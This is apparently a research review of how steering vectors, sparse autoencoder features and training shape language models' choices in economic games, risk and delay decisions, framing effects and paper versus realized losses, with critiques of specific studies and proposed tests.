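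To avoid features tied to one wording, the researchers repeated the calculation on eight variations of the prompt pair. Three changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, three used "prosocial" or "egoistic" as the adjectives, and two described the transfer differently. For each pair and layer, they shortlisted up to 1,000 active features with the largest absolute scores. They kept a feature only if it made the shortlist for all nine pairs and its score had the same sign each time. They then ranked the remaining features by average absolute score and selected the top 2,048, which are most common in the middle layers, around layer 20.

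This screen guards well against features for "$100" or for the word "generous". But every pair still contrasts two adjectives for a person, and every prompt asks for the other player's share, so a feature for playing a selfish character would pass, as would one that promotes small numbers. Asking for the amount kept would distinguish these two features, as it would for Cook and colleagues' vector.

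### What the labels "System 1" and "System 2" mean here

Zhang and colleagues sorted the candidates using six benchmarks. Three call for fairly direct judgments, such as whether a sentence about a film is positive. The other three call for several steps of reasoning, such as school math problems. With 30 questions from each benchmark, they counted the questions on which a feature was active and computed

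D = (reasoning count − direct count) / (reasoning count + direct count)

A feature active on 40 reasoning questions and 10 direct ones has a D of 0.6. After dropping rarely active features, the paper labels the third of the remaining features with the lowest D "System 1" (327 features) and the third with the highest D "System 2" (328). The names come from a theory about fast and slow thinking in people. The other 1,393 candidates have neither label, and by subtraction about 1,065 of those were too rarely active on the benchmarks to rank.

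Zhang and colleagues also listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes and matched these against a hand-made dictionary. Among features that matched the dictionary's words about strategy, 67.4% counted as self-interested and 32.6% as fair. Most of the fair ones were in the System 2 group. The researchers suggest that fairness may be more closely linked to deliberation, as in theories that people need self-control to override selfish impulses, but add that the labels don't show that the model has such processes.

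The examples suggest a simpler interpretation, that the System 2 group includes features for numbers. One System 2 feature promotes "zero" and "0", and another promotes "split" and "50". "0" and "50" are the two most obvious answers to the dictator game, and the dictionary labels "0" as self-interest and "50" as fairness. Math problems are full of quantities, so number features would tend to be active on them and end up in the System 2 group. The model also had to answer with only a number, so it couldn't deliberate in writing. The dictionary has other odd entries, since a feature counts as self-interested if just one of its ten tokens is "cannot" or "small".

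### Patching the features

In the patching test, the researchers ran the model on one prompt and replaced the strengths of selected features with their values from the other prompt. This changes less than swapping a whole activation vector, because everything outside the selected features stays the same.

Under the generous prompt, setting the System 2 features to the values they had under the selfish prompt cut the average gift by 10.3 points. The same swap cut it by 1.0 point for the System 1 features and by 0.6 for an equal number of random features from the unlabeled candidates. The reverse patches, under the selfish prompt, raised gifts in a similar pattern. Patching both labeled groups together had nearly as large an effect as patching all 2,048 candidates.

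The 10.3 points are 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Mean gifts can also obscure how the model's answers are distributed. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) tested the same Llama model on a $20 dictator game. In the 571 of 1,000 trials where the model got the final sums right, it gave half 65% of the time and nothing 35% of the time. If answers to the $100 game are also mostly 50 or 0, a 10.3-point fall means about a fifth of the total probability moved from "50" to "0". A few features that promote those two tokens could account for much of that shift.

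The random comparison is fairly strict because the randomly chosen features had passed the same screen. But it matches the number of features and not how much they change between the prompts, so the System 2 patch may simply have changed the model's activations more.

Layer depth is another possible reason for the difference between the groups. System 1 features are more common in layers 13 to 20 and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26. After a patch in an earlier layer, later layers can still attend to the word "selfish" or "generous" in the prompt and restore what the patch removed. After a later patch, fewer layers remain to do this, and the patch may also act on a decision that has already formed. Comparing the two groups within the same layers would test this explanation.

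Features that promote emotional words had little effect when patched. Of the candidate features that matched the dictionary's emotional words, 89.9% were negative, and Zhang and colleagues speculate that the model's giving may be closer to avoiding guilt than to seeking satisfaction. The small effect of patching counts against that idea.

### One direction in several games

For steering, Zhang and colleagues combined the labeled features into one vector per layer. Each feature's direction enters in proportion to Δf, its strength under the generous prompt minus its strength under the selfish one:

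v = Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

The researchers added this vector, multiplied by a strength α, while the model answered prompts with no adjective. In the dictator game, positive values of α moved gifts toward an equal split and negative values moved them toward zero. Positive values could raise gifts only slightly before reaching an equal split, because the model already gave 46.4% without the vector.

The trust game is a better test because its prompts don't mention selfishness, so any effect of the vector there can't come from cancelling the effect of that word. The model starts with $100 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with α at 1, and 2.8% with α at −1. Steering also shifted two other kinds of giving in the expected direction: contributions to a shared fund, and gifts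 in dictator games where the recipient got either a quarter or four times the amount sent.

When the model played the responder in the ultimatum game and had to name the lowest offer it would accept, steering toward generosity unexpectedly raised that figure. An altruist would accept less, since refusing also leaves the proposer with nothing. Someone who cares about equal treatment might demand more, so the result suggests that steering increased concern for fairness rather than altruism. However, a vector that moves answers toward 50 would also raise the figure.

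In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect when they used a prompt. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to be altruistic, the lowest offer it accepted fell from about 30 out of 100 to about 10. They count acceptance as altruism, although a selfish responder would also accept any positive amount. The two studies differ in model and wording, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that Zhang and colleagues' vector represents an altruistic character. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B to act as "a generous responder" would test whether the word and the vector push the same model in opposite directions.

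Zhang and colleagues used three puzzles with tempting wrong answers to check that steering doesn't just change numbers. In one, a bat and ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Steering had almost no effect on the answers, which rules out a general push toward larger numbers. It doesn't rule out a push toward "50" in questions about dividing money, because the puzzles have small, definite answers and nothing to divide.

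The dictator games with multipliers can better separate a preference for equal payoffs from a preference for the number 50. When the recipient gets four times the transfer, giving $20 leaves both players with $80. When the recipient gets a quarter of the transfer, equal payoffs require giving $80. A preference for equal payoffs should therefore move gifts toward $20 in the first game and $80 in the second, while a preference for the number 50 should move them toward $50 in both. The average transfer can rise in both games under either preference, so distinguishing them requires looking at where the answers cluster.

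A second study also tested one direction across several games, with less success. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found a direction in Llama-3-8B that controls cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the model's activation along this direction at a single layer and token varied the probability of "Cooperate" between 0 and 0.925. Without intervention, the probability was 0.39. The direction did not control the model's choices in matching pennies.

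In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, but a lone stag hunter earns nothing. A player who hunts hare earns 3. Pushing the model toward cooperation made it choose hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as partial transfer, since it shows that the direction does more than promote one word. But we would expect a cooperative player to hunt stag, so the result is poor evidence for a general inclination to cooperate.

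The direction is also hard to reproduce. Three new extractions produced vectors almost identical to each other but nearly perpendicular to the original, and this new direction barely shifted the choice in the same test.

### Evidence for and against an assigned character

Zhang and colleagues assign the model a character, so their result bears most directly on the character explanation. One version of that explanation is the persona selection model, which *R²A* (2026) summarizes as the view that pretraining gives a model the capacity to simulate many characters, and that post-training and context together determine which one it expresses. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed directions for characters from a list of 275 roles, including an editor and a jester, and examined where the default assistant sits among them. The word "selfish" could plausibly move the model along such a direction.

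If so, the features represent a role the model can play on request, and they may not be involved when nobody requests it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) similarly notes that a character can be nearly absent under the default prompt and still appear strongly when the model is prompted for it. Steering toward selfishness can't show whether the default behavior depends on the features, because it adds the character to a neutral prompt. Removing the features from the neutral run would be more informative. If gifts stayed near 46%, the default would not depend on them.

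*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) provides the best support for the character explanation. Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to emphasize either helping others or self-interest. They computed the mean difference in activations between the two sets of answers and added this vector at layer 20 while the model played six games. The dilemmas were about things like helping coworkers, so this vector is less likely than Zhang and colleagues' to contain a preference for "50".

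In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a steering strength of 3. The word "kind" also appeared more often in the explanations, at 1.1 times per answer compared with 0.02 without steering. At a strength of −3, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer instead of 0.2. Steering thus changed generosity and tone together, as a change of character should.

But the model's words and choices sometimes changed by different amounts, or in different directions. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the model's altruism tripled as steering strength rose from 0 to 5, while the amount offered rose by only half. A second vector, for forgiveness, made the model sound more forgiving toward a partner who had betrayed it but send that partner less money. The steered model wrote about rebuilding trust carefully, with small amounts. A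 cautious but forgiving character might behave that way. But if any combination of tone and choice can count as a character, the explanation predicts very little.

Fan and colleagues' autoencoder results suggest another difference between prompting a model to play a character and strengthening a feature. In their ultimatum game, the ten most active features under the altruistic prompt were more like those under the ordinary prompt than those in a run with a strengthened altruism feature. Yet the altruistic prompt had a large effect on what the model accepted. It therefore seems to work at least partly through a different mechanism from strengthening the feature, although a top-ten list could miss a small change that matters. One of the active features was labeled as relating to experimental procedures in research studies, which hints that the model represents the game as an experiment. Nobody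 has tested whether that feature affects the model's choice.

Giving the model a demographic character has much weaker effects. Ma gave the dictator a gender and an age, and neither significantly affected whether it gave anything. Two features of the situation did significantly affect the odds of a nonzero transfer, which were 2.9 times as high when the model could only give as when it could also take money, and 2.3 times as high when it would meet the recipient later. The first difference isn't a pure framing effect, because letting the model take money changes its available options.

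Ma then steered along a direction for "female" at 61 strengths and 31 layers. Of the 1,891 settings, 320 gave a statistically significant effect of gender on giving. The effect was positive in 315 of them, even though half the strengths pushed away from "female". Steering strength had almost no correlation with the size of the effect.

We would expect about the same numbers if the steering did nothing. Before any steering, the estimated effect of a female persona was 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.19. If the true effect were 0.21 and every setting just repeated the experiment, roughly a fifth of the settings would reach significance by chance, nearly all of them positive. The observed share was 17%. The study therefore gives no evidence that a simple gender direction controls generosity, though traits such as selfishness could still matter.

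Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results favor word association over a cooperative character as the explanation for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Three larger models cooperated in every round when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but in only 36% to 52% of rounds when the actions were called "Circle" and "Square" and the description was neutral. Inside Llama-3-8B, a late surge toward cooperation disappeared with the new names. A cooperative character should have produced similar behavior under both sets of names, since the payoffs were the same. The surge was stronger in the base model, so post-training didn't create it.

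### Why steering works better in one direction

Sun and Zhang found that steering away from altruism had much less effect than steering toward it. The model became slightly more selfish down to a steering strength of −2, but below that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. In Llama's dictator game, by contrast, offers had more room to move toward selfishness than toward generosity.

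| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen 2.5-7B |
| Source of the vector | One adjective in a dictator prompt | Written answers to moral dilemmas |
| Average gift without steering | 46.4% | About 15% |
| The default resembles | The generous condition | The self-interested condition |
| Steering toward altruism | Gifts move toward an equal split | Gifts rise to 55% |
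| Steering away from it | Gifts move toward zero | Gifts fall slightly, then rise |

Part of the asymmetry comes from where each model starts. A model that gives $15 can lower its gift by at most $15 but can raise it by $85. The size of the asymmetry also depends on the unit of measurement. In the trust game, steering raised Llama's investment by 26.8 points and lowered it by 13.6, a ratio of about two to one. If we assume for simplicity that the model only ever answers 50 or 0, the probability of "50" rises from 33% to 86% when steered up and falls to 6% when steered down. These shifts are close to symmetric in logits, at about +2.6 and −2.1.

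Strong negative steering may have raised Qwen's offers by damaging the model, since starting points can't explain the rise. Qwen's answers became less coherent at large strengths, with reasons that didn't match the decision and occasional switches into Chinese, and a model in that state may default to a round number. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test this, because if damage is the cause, offers should rise whatever the vector's direction.

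Lekeas and Stamatopoulos offer another explanation, that a positive push amplifies a process already running while a negative push can only suppress it. This could explain offers levelling off under negative steering, but not rising. Negative steering also had a strong effect along their own direction, where a push of −5 raised the probability of defecting from 0.607 to 0.995.

Sun and Zhang's own suggestion is that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. A little algebra shows why that would matter. The vector from selfish to altruistic activations is the sum of two steps:

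v = [h(altruistic) − h(neutral)] + [h(neutral) − h(selfish)]

In Qwen, answers with no instruction and with selfish instructions had similar positions along the altruism vector, v. If they are also similar in other respects, the difference between them is small and v is mostly what an altruistic instruction adds. Subtracting v from the neutral state would then produce a state that neither instruction produces, rather than a selfish one, and there is no reason to expect sensible offers from it.

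If altruism is a single scale, the two steps must point the same way. Both research teams could check this with their three kinds of prompt by computing each step separately and measuring the angle between them. If the angle is small, one scale may be enough, and the odd results at large strengths probably come from damage to the model. If the steps are close to perpendicular, "more altruistic" and "less selfish" are different changes inside the model, and a frame could cause one without the other.

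Even if a single scale captured the model's own generosity, it would leave out the model's predictions about other players. Sun and Zhang built a separate vector for expecting altruism from the other player, and it changed these predictions more than the original altruism vector did. In the trust game, a frame could therefore raise the amount sent by increasing the predicted chance that the other player will return money, without making the model more altruistic.

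## Risk and delay: a shared internal direction, and the effect of training

In the trust game, being generous and expecting generosity had separate steering vectors. Risk and time preferences may instead share one direction. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), found that pushing a model toward risky lotteries also made it more willing to wait for money. If the two preferences do share a direction, a frame that seems to concern only risk could also change how a model weighs money today against money next year.

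### One direction for two preferences

Leng and Nguyen used standard vignettes to confirm that several current models avoid risk and discount delayed money. They then trained a sparse linear probe on contrasting prompts that elicited risk-averse or risk-seeking answers. The fitting procedure penalizes nonzero weights, so the probe ignores most coordinates of the activation. The probe gives one direction, and the position of a prompt's activations along it predicted how cautious or bold the model's lottery choice would be.

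Steering along the direction changed the lottery choices as intended. It also changed the implied discount rate, which is the interest a model would need to accept money later instead of now. Steering toward risk-seeking lowered the rate, making the model more patient, and steering toward risk aversion raised it. Dictator offers became only slightly more self-interested, and not in every model. This is a useful control, because steering that just damaged the models would probably have disturbed those offers too. But a model that almost always splits the money equally may need strong steering before its offers change, and the abstract gives no effect sizes.

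The paper's full title ends with "Mirrors Human Biases", which fits the separate tendencies, since both people and models avoid risk and discount the future, but not the link between them. Leng and Nguyen describe a positive correlation between risk aversion and patience in people, whereas the steered models became less patient as they became more risk-averse. In a talk on the same work, *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng (2026) dropped the phrase from the title and suggested that models couple the two preferences differently from people.

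The two signs also measure different things. The human correlation is across people, some of whom may be both cautious and patient because of a third factor, such as age. Steering compares the same model's choices with and without the intervention. A correlation across many models would be closer to the human figure, and it could have either sign.

The sign in the models has a simple possible explanation. Suppose a model values $100 in a year at 0.9 times the utility of $100 today. If its utility is proportional to money, it will accept $90 now instead, which implies a discount rate of 11%. If the utility of x dollars is √x, which makes the model risk-averse, it will accept any amount above $81:

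√x = 0.9 × √100 = 9, so x = 81

An economist who looked only at the dollar amounts would then infer a discount rate of 23%, although the model's underlying patience hasn't changed. The 0.9 could also be the model's estimate of the probability that the money arrives, in which case waiting is a gamble that a risk-averse model should avoid. Either way, one curved utility function would link risk and delay, as the stored-value explanation predicts. Researchers could test the first possibility by estimating the curvature from lotteries and correcting for it, and the second by telling the model that the later payment is guaranteed.

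The sign is hard to explain with the obvious risk-seeking character, a reckless gambler, who should want the money now. But an experienced investor takes risks and also waits, so the character explanation is still possible if the contrasting prompts suggested someone like that.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, found the same link between risk and delay by training models instead of steering them. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to answer as if such a description were always in the prompt. After training, all four models preferred immediate rewards more strongly, which was the largest consistent side effect on the behavioral tests.

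This agreement makes it less likely that the link is a quirk of one probe. However, Dhoot and colleagues measured the change against the untrained models, so part of it could come from the training procedure itself. The wording of the descriptions could also contribute, since one expresses a preference for "modest, reliable compensation", which might lead a model to choose a small reward now.

### A direction built from the model's own choices

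A direction built from contrasting prompts, such as Cook and colleagues' fairness vector, may capture an instruction or a character. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) instead built a direction from Gemma-2-9B's choices between gambles, using prompts that didn't tell the model how to behave.

Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. The model chose between two gambles, the chosen one stayed, and a new random gamble replaced the other. Zhu and colleagues repeated this for 3,000 choices, shuffling the order of the options and showing the model no history. The method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, treats the gambles that stay as samples from a distribution π, on the assumption that

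P(new gamble wins) = π(new) / (π(new) + π(old))

Under this rule, the chain moves from the old gamble to the new one as often as it moves back, so it spends time at each gamble in proportion to π. Dividing the top and bottom by π(new) gives the familiar formula for choosing between two options, with ln π in place of the logits. The researchers can therefore estimate a utility for each gamble from how often the chain visits it, without assuming a formula such as μ − βR. They do have to assume that a gamble's utility doesn't depend on which gamble it is compared with.

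The resulting map of preferences resembled neither the predictions of expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome's utility by its probability, nor those of prospect theory. The comparison was visual, but it counts against the version of the stored-value explanation that uses prospect theory's formula.

To find the direction, Zhu and colleagues showed the model each gamble alone, asked it to describe the gamble's appeal in one word, and recorded the activations. They fitted a sparse regression that predicted the estimated preference for each gamble from these activations, and used the regression weights as the steering vector. For comparison, they built a second vector from the model's stated willingness to pay for each gamble, and a third from the difference between words about risk and words about safety.

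They tested the vectors on four choices: an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 against a certain $5, and the same two with losses instead of gains. Adding either of the vectors built from the model's behavior moved its choices toward the gamble, and subtracting it moved them toward the sure option. The word-list vector had little effect.

That comparison doesn't show that behavior is a better source than instructions, because the word lists contain no instructions, and Leng and Nguyen's direction, which came from contrasting prompts, did steer choices. The lists are also a poor contrast for risk. "Loss" is on the risk list and "gain" is on the safety list, so the difference between the lists mixes how risky something is with whether it is good or bad.

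It is also unclear whether the behavioral vector represents an attitude to risk. Any sensible chooser, cautious or bold, prefers a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, so much of the variation that the regression predicts could come from how good the gambles are rather than how risky they are. If so, the vector is closer to a stored value for gambles than to an attitude to risk. Repeating the regression using only gambles that have an expected value of $50 but differ in spread would distinguish these explanations.

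Steering worked best at layers 39 and 41, close to the output, and the sample test prompt lists the gamble as option A. If the gamble was always option A, the vectors may only have made the model more likely to answer "A".

Other tests make it unlikely that the effect is only on the choice of answer letter. Vectors from the same method changed how the model rated 150 real-life risks on a scale from 1 to 7, and how it wrote about them. Steering toward risk produced phrases such as "a minor offense", while steering away from it produced "never right". These phrases differ in moral disapproval as much as in risk, so the vector may represent more than risk, like the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found could override refusals.

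The regression also produces a different vector at each layer, so success at one layer is weak evidence about the vector at another. The vector from choices and the vector from willingness to pay were supposed to capture the same preference. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1 and 0.64 at layer 41, so only the later vectors appear to measure the same thing.

### Large sums and words about the future

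Patience also depends on how a choice over time is presented. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models show three effects known from people:

- The magnitude effect: larger sums make people more patient.
- The sign effect: people discount delayed losses less than delayed gains.
- The hidden-zero effect: people become more patient when "$50 today" becomes "$50 today and $0 in a month".

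Only the hidden-zero effect is a framing effect in the strict sense, because the other two change the outcomes.

The models also discounted exponentially, valuing a reward of x dollars after t months at xδᵗ, whereas people's choices are better fit by the hyperbolic formula x / (1 + kt). If k is 0.25, a person prefers $100 now to $120 in a month, because the delayed $120 is worth $96 to them today. If both payments are delayed by another year, their values fall to $25 and about $28, and the person prefers the $120. An exponential discounter never reverses a preference like this, because the extra year multiplies both values by the same factor.

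The second difference is that the models showed no decimal effect, which is people's tendency to be less patient about round sums than about sums with odd cents. The researchers conclude that the models aren't simply reproducing published findings. The lack of hyperbolic discounting supports this better than the lack of a decimal effect, because hyperbolic discounting is much more widely known. However, economics textbooks teach exponential discounting as the rational standard, so a model could also have learned that from its training data.

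For the magnitude effect, the researchers propose an explanation based on embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents the meaning of words. In the models' embedding spaces, large sums lay closer to words about delay and the future than small sums did. A large sum might therefore push the model toward the later option simply because it resembles the words that describe that option. This is a concrete form of the word-association explanation, which we can write as

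logit gap (later − now) = effect of the stated terms + c × (similarity to future words − similarity to present words)

where c is the strength of the push. A sum can change the second term without the model working out whether waiting is worthwhile.

The embedding result shows that the model associates large amounts with the future, but not that this association affects its choices. Large sums often appear in texts about pensions and mortgages, so almost any model trained on such texts would place them near words about the future. A direct test would remove the part of the activation at each amount that points toward future words, then check whether the magnitude effect shrinks. The researchers also extend the explanation to framing in general, although the reported distances concern only amounts. The hidden-zero effect needs a separate analysis because the amounts stay the same and the added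 text is a zero.

An easier test, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to write $50 and $60 as 5,000 and 6,000 cents. The values stay the same, but the numbers are larger. If the embeddings of the larger numbers lie closer to the future, the embedding explanation predicts more patience, while the stored-value explanation predicts no change. The researcher would also have to check that the model converts cents correctly.

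### Instruction tuning makes choices more regular and more responsive to roles

If pretraining creates associations like these, base models should already have them. But comparing a base model with its post-trained version is hard, because base models often answer questions about economic choices erratically.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compares two base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have learned from example requests and answers. The researchers gave the models a 13-item personal finance questionnaire, on which a score of 18 or less means low risk tolerance and 33 or more means high. They also had the models choose between lotteries, fitted about ten families of utility functions to the choices, and checked how often the best one predicted a new choice.

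| | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score, neutral prompt | 27.8 | 25.6 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| Risk score, cautious role | 21.4 | 14.7 | 17.9 | 15.9 |
| Risk score, aggressive role | 31.2 | 42.2 | 38.2 | 44.6 |
| Lottery choices predicted | 70% | 94% | 75% | 83% |

Tuning lowered the neutral scores by only 2 to 4 points, but it increased the effect of an assigned role much more. The gap between the cautious and aggressive roles grew from about 10 points to 27 in Llama and from 20 to 29 in Qwen. If the character explanation is right and a frame works as a hint about who is answering, a model that follows such hints more closely should also be more sensitive to frames, even if its training data contained nothing about gains and losses.

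The formulas might predict a model's choices better after tuning because tuning gives the model something like a utility function, or because it makes the answers less random. If a model picks its preferred option 75% of the time on every question, even a formula that describes the preference perfectly will predict only 75% of its choices on average. Wang and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the difference is probably due to sampling noise. Fitting the formulas to logit gaps instead of sampled choices would remove that noise.

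Wang and colleagues also conclude that models trained on human preferences fit utility functions poorly. This training usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. But the conclusion rests on a mathematics model, at 74%, and a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at 60%, and neither isolates the effect of preference training. Wang and colleagues further confuse the comparison by describing the tuned Qwen model, which fits better, as trained to align with human preferences.

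### Swapping the training data

The view that post-training creates biases goes back to *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which reported little or no bias in base models and pronounced biases in their tuned versions. It also suggested that learning from human feedback could amplify biases further. But a base model that chooses almost at random would also have a bias score near zero, even if it had already learned the associations that would bias its choices once it started answering properly.

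This is why the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, which swapped the instruction data between two base models, is more informative. The base model mattered more for the overall pattern of biases, but the scores for individual biases are less uniform. For framing and loss aversion, the researchers compared the model's answers to a neutral prompt and a biasing one, and divided the difference by the larger answer. Answers of 6 and 3 would therefore give a score of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the difference matches the human bias. These are averages over three training runs:

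| Base model | Instruction data | Framing | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5-11B | Flan | 0.11 | −0.02 |

The framing score depends almost entirely on the base model, while loss aversion depends on the instruction data. Loss aversion is positive after training on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, but slightly negative after training on Flan, a collection of over a thousand language tasks. So the two tendencies, which prospect theory combines in one value function, may come from different stages of training. Hyperbolic discounting scores averaged between −0.06 and 0.08 in all four combinations of base model and instruction data, so these models showed no consistent bias toward immediate rewards.

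The original models fit the pattern less well. Flan-T5, which its developers trained fully on the original Flan collection, has a framing score of 0.44. Itzhak and colleagues trained their version from the same base with LoRA, on about 350,000 of the collection's 15 million examples, and it averages 0.11. The original OLMo model trained on Tulu-2 has a loss-aversion score of −0.02, rather than 0.19. Scores also varied between training runs, with framing scores for T5 trained on Flan ranging from −0.06 to 0.29. Pretraining evidently influences the overall pattern of biases, but fuller training on the same kind of data may create a large framing effect in a model that starts with a small one.

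### Caution as a norm and caution as a character

The trained-norm explanation accounts better for models' general level of caution. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) extended their earlier study to 50 models and repeated the safety training on five. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Their most detailed results are for an already instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so they show the effect of further safety training on an assistant rather than a base model.

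That model received $10 and could stake any part of it on a bet with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. It staked $5.65 on average before training and $1.05 afterwards. When it received $100, its average stake fell from $58.75 to $0. The training set had only 178 examples. Ouyang and colleagues also trained separate versions on the examples for honesty and for helpfulness, which don't contain the word "risk". Both versions described themselves as risk-averse every time.

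Training on examples about honesty couldn't have directly taught a norm of financial caution. It may instead have strengthened a careful assistant character that is also cautious about money. If so, the trained-norm and character explanations overlap here, because the norm comes from a character that post-training selected.

But part of the result may not reflect a preference. After training on all three kinds of example, the model staked nothing whether Ouyang and colleagues told it to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. The version trained only on harmlessness still followed these instructions, staking $0.10, $4.39 and $9.00 respectively. The combined training seems to have given the first model a fixed answer to this question, which looks like extreme caution but might be closer to a refusal. Training the model on 178 ordinary dialogues would show how much of the change comes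 from the ethical content.

Dhoot and colleagues' training results give more direct support for the character explanation. They wrote some descriptions as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", and others as procedures, beginning with phrases like "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". The identity statements produced more of the intended choices in all four models. The models also became more cautious when choosing between two options with numerical odds, most clearly in the Gemma family, even though the training prompts included no such choices. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues trained models on lottery choices, the models changed mainly in their financial decisions and much less in their answers to questions about health, ethics or social life.

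Developers can therefore make a model cautious by describing a character, by safety training or, as Buchanan and Foster showed, by training it to a chosen degree of risk aversion. But general caution is not a framing effect. The swap experiment also makes it harder to attribute risk framing to a trained norm, because after training on the same instruction data, one base model had about four times the framing score of the other. A norm learned from that data could explain this difference only if it depended on what the base model had already learned.

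Researchers could test this directly by giving the $50 and $100 prompts to versions of Ouyang and colleagues' models from before and after safety training and measuring the logit gap between the gamble and the sure option. In the earlier invented example, the gap was −1.0 in the gain frame and +0.6 in the loss frame. If safety training added the same caution to both, lowering each gap by 2, the model would gamble 5% of the time instead of 27% in the gain frame, and 20% instead of 65% in the loss frame. Researchers who only counted choices would see the framing effect fall from 38 percentage points to 15, even though the difference between the two gaps would still be 1.6 logits. That difference would change if the model had learned a norm that applies in only one frame.

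## Paper and realized losses: a distinction the model encodes but may not use

The $50 and $100 prompts move the reference point by stating that the reader already has $100. Settling an earlier loss should move it too. A gambler who is $60 down and still at the table has a paper loss, which becomes a realized loss when the gambler cashes out. The gambler's wealth and the next bet are the same in both cases, but people tend to take more risk while the loss is still on paper, which economists call the realization effect.

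Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the distinction between paper and realized outcomes in language models' wagers, in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 4B, and in that model's response to steering. They could read it from the activations, but steering the model along the corresponding direction didn't reliably change its wagers.

### Why people bet more before a loss is settled

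Some studies had found that people take more risk after losing, and others that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, reconciled these findings by separating paper losses from realized ones. In Imas's first experiment, people made four bets. After the third, those in one group who had lost money handed it back to the experimenter, while those in the other group only learned their balance. People with paper losses then raised their stakes by 23 cents on average, and those with realized losses cut theirs by 15.

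The usual explanation is mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate accounts and judging outcomes within each. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) formalize this in *Closing a mental account*. As in prospect theory, a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain. While the account is open, a win that cancels an earlier loss also counts λ times as much as an ordinary gain. Settling closes the account and resets its balance to zero.

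For example, take a λ of 2 and a €1 bet on a die, with a one-in-six chance of winning €6 and otherwise a loss of €1:

- After a settled loss, the bet is worth (1/6 × 6) − (5/6 × 2 × 1) = −0.67.
- With a €6 loss still on paper, it is worth (1/6 × 2 × 6) − (5/6 × 2 × 1) = +0.33.

So the same person refuses the bet in the first case and takes it in the second. If the stored-value explanation is right, the internal value of a bet should depend on whether an earlier loss has been realized.

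The effect in people is less robust than Imas's result suggests. When Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 203 people, the difference after losses was 16 cents instead of 38 and not statistically significant, though the difference after gains, 22 cents, was. In two further experiments, with bets that didn't offer a small chance of a large win, they found no significant effect. Casino records partly support the effect. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, found that slot-machine players took more risk after losses within a visit, but less after a large loss on an earlier visit. Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024), in *A Clean Slate*, had online gamblers cash out of one simulated website and deposit the money in another. This reduced the bets of people without gambling problems, but didn't significantly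 affect loss-chasing in people with gambling problems. A model that didn't show the effect would therefore not be especially unlike people, particularly for ordinary investments.

### Wagers that respond to wording, but not as people's do

Walsh and Barkett collected 54,450 responses from 25 models. The prompts covered 11 conditions, which varied the earlier gain or loss and whether it was on paper or realized. Each model gave a wager for the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs (CHF), and a risk level for a slot machine, from 1 to 5.

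The model wagered more after large paper losses than after breaking even on paper, and less after small paper losses or paper gains. It also wagered more after larger realized losses than after small ones, whereas the gamblers studied by Flepp and colleagues took less risk after large realized losses. This difference is evidence against the recall explanation, at least for the casino finding. Larger losses also put larger numbers in the prompt, which might raise the wager whatever the numbers mean.

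However, Walsh and Barkett compared paper outcomes with a paper baseline and realized outcomes with a realized baseline, which doesn't measure the realization effect itself. That effect is the difference between wagers after a paper loss and wagers after a realized loss of the same size. The difference could have the same sign as in humans even if larger losses raise wagers in both cases.

### A direction that separates the two cases

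For the internal tests, Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts on topics such as investments, budgets, reimbursements and casino visits. In each pair, one prompt left the outcome open and the other settled it. They averaged the difference in layer 18 activations over 756 pairs to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along it.

| Prompts | Pairs | Mean gap (settled minus open) | Pairs in which the settled prompt scores higher |
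|---|---|---|---|
| Used to build the direction | 756 | 417 | 89% |
| Held out | 756 | 413 | 91% |
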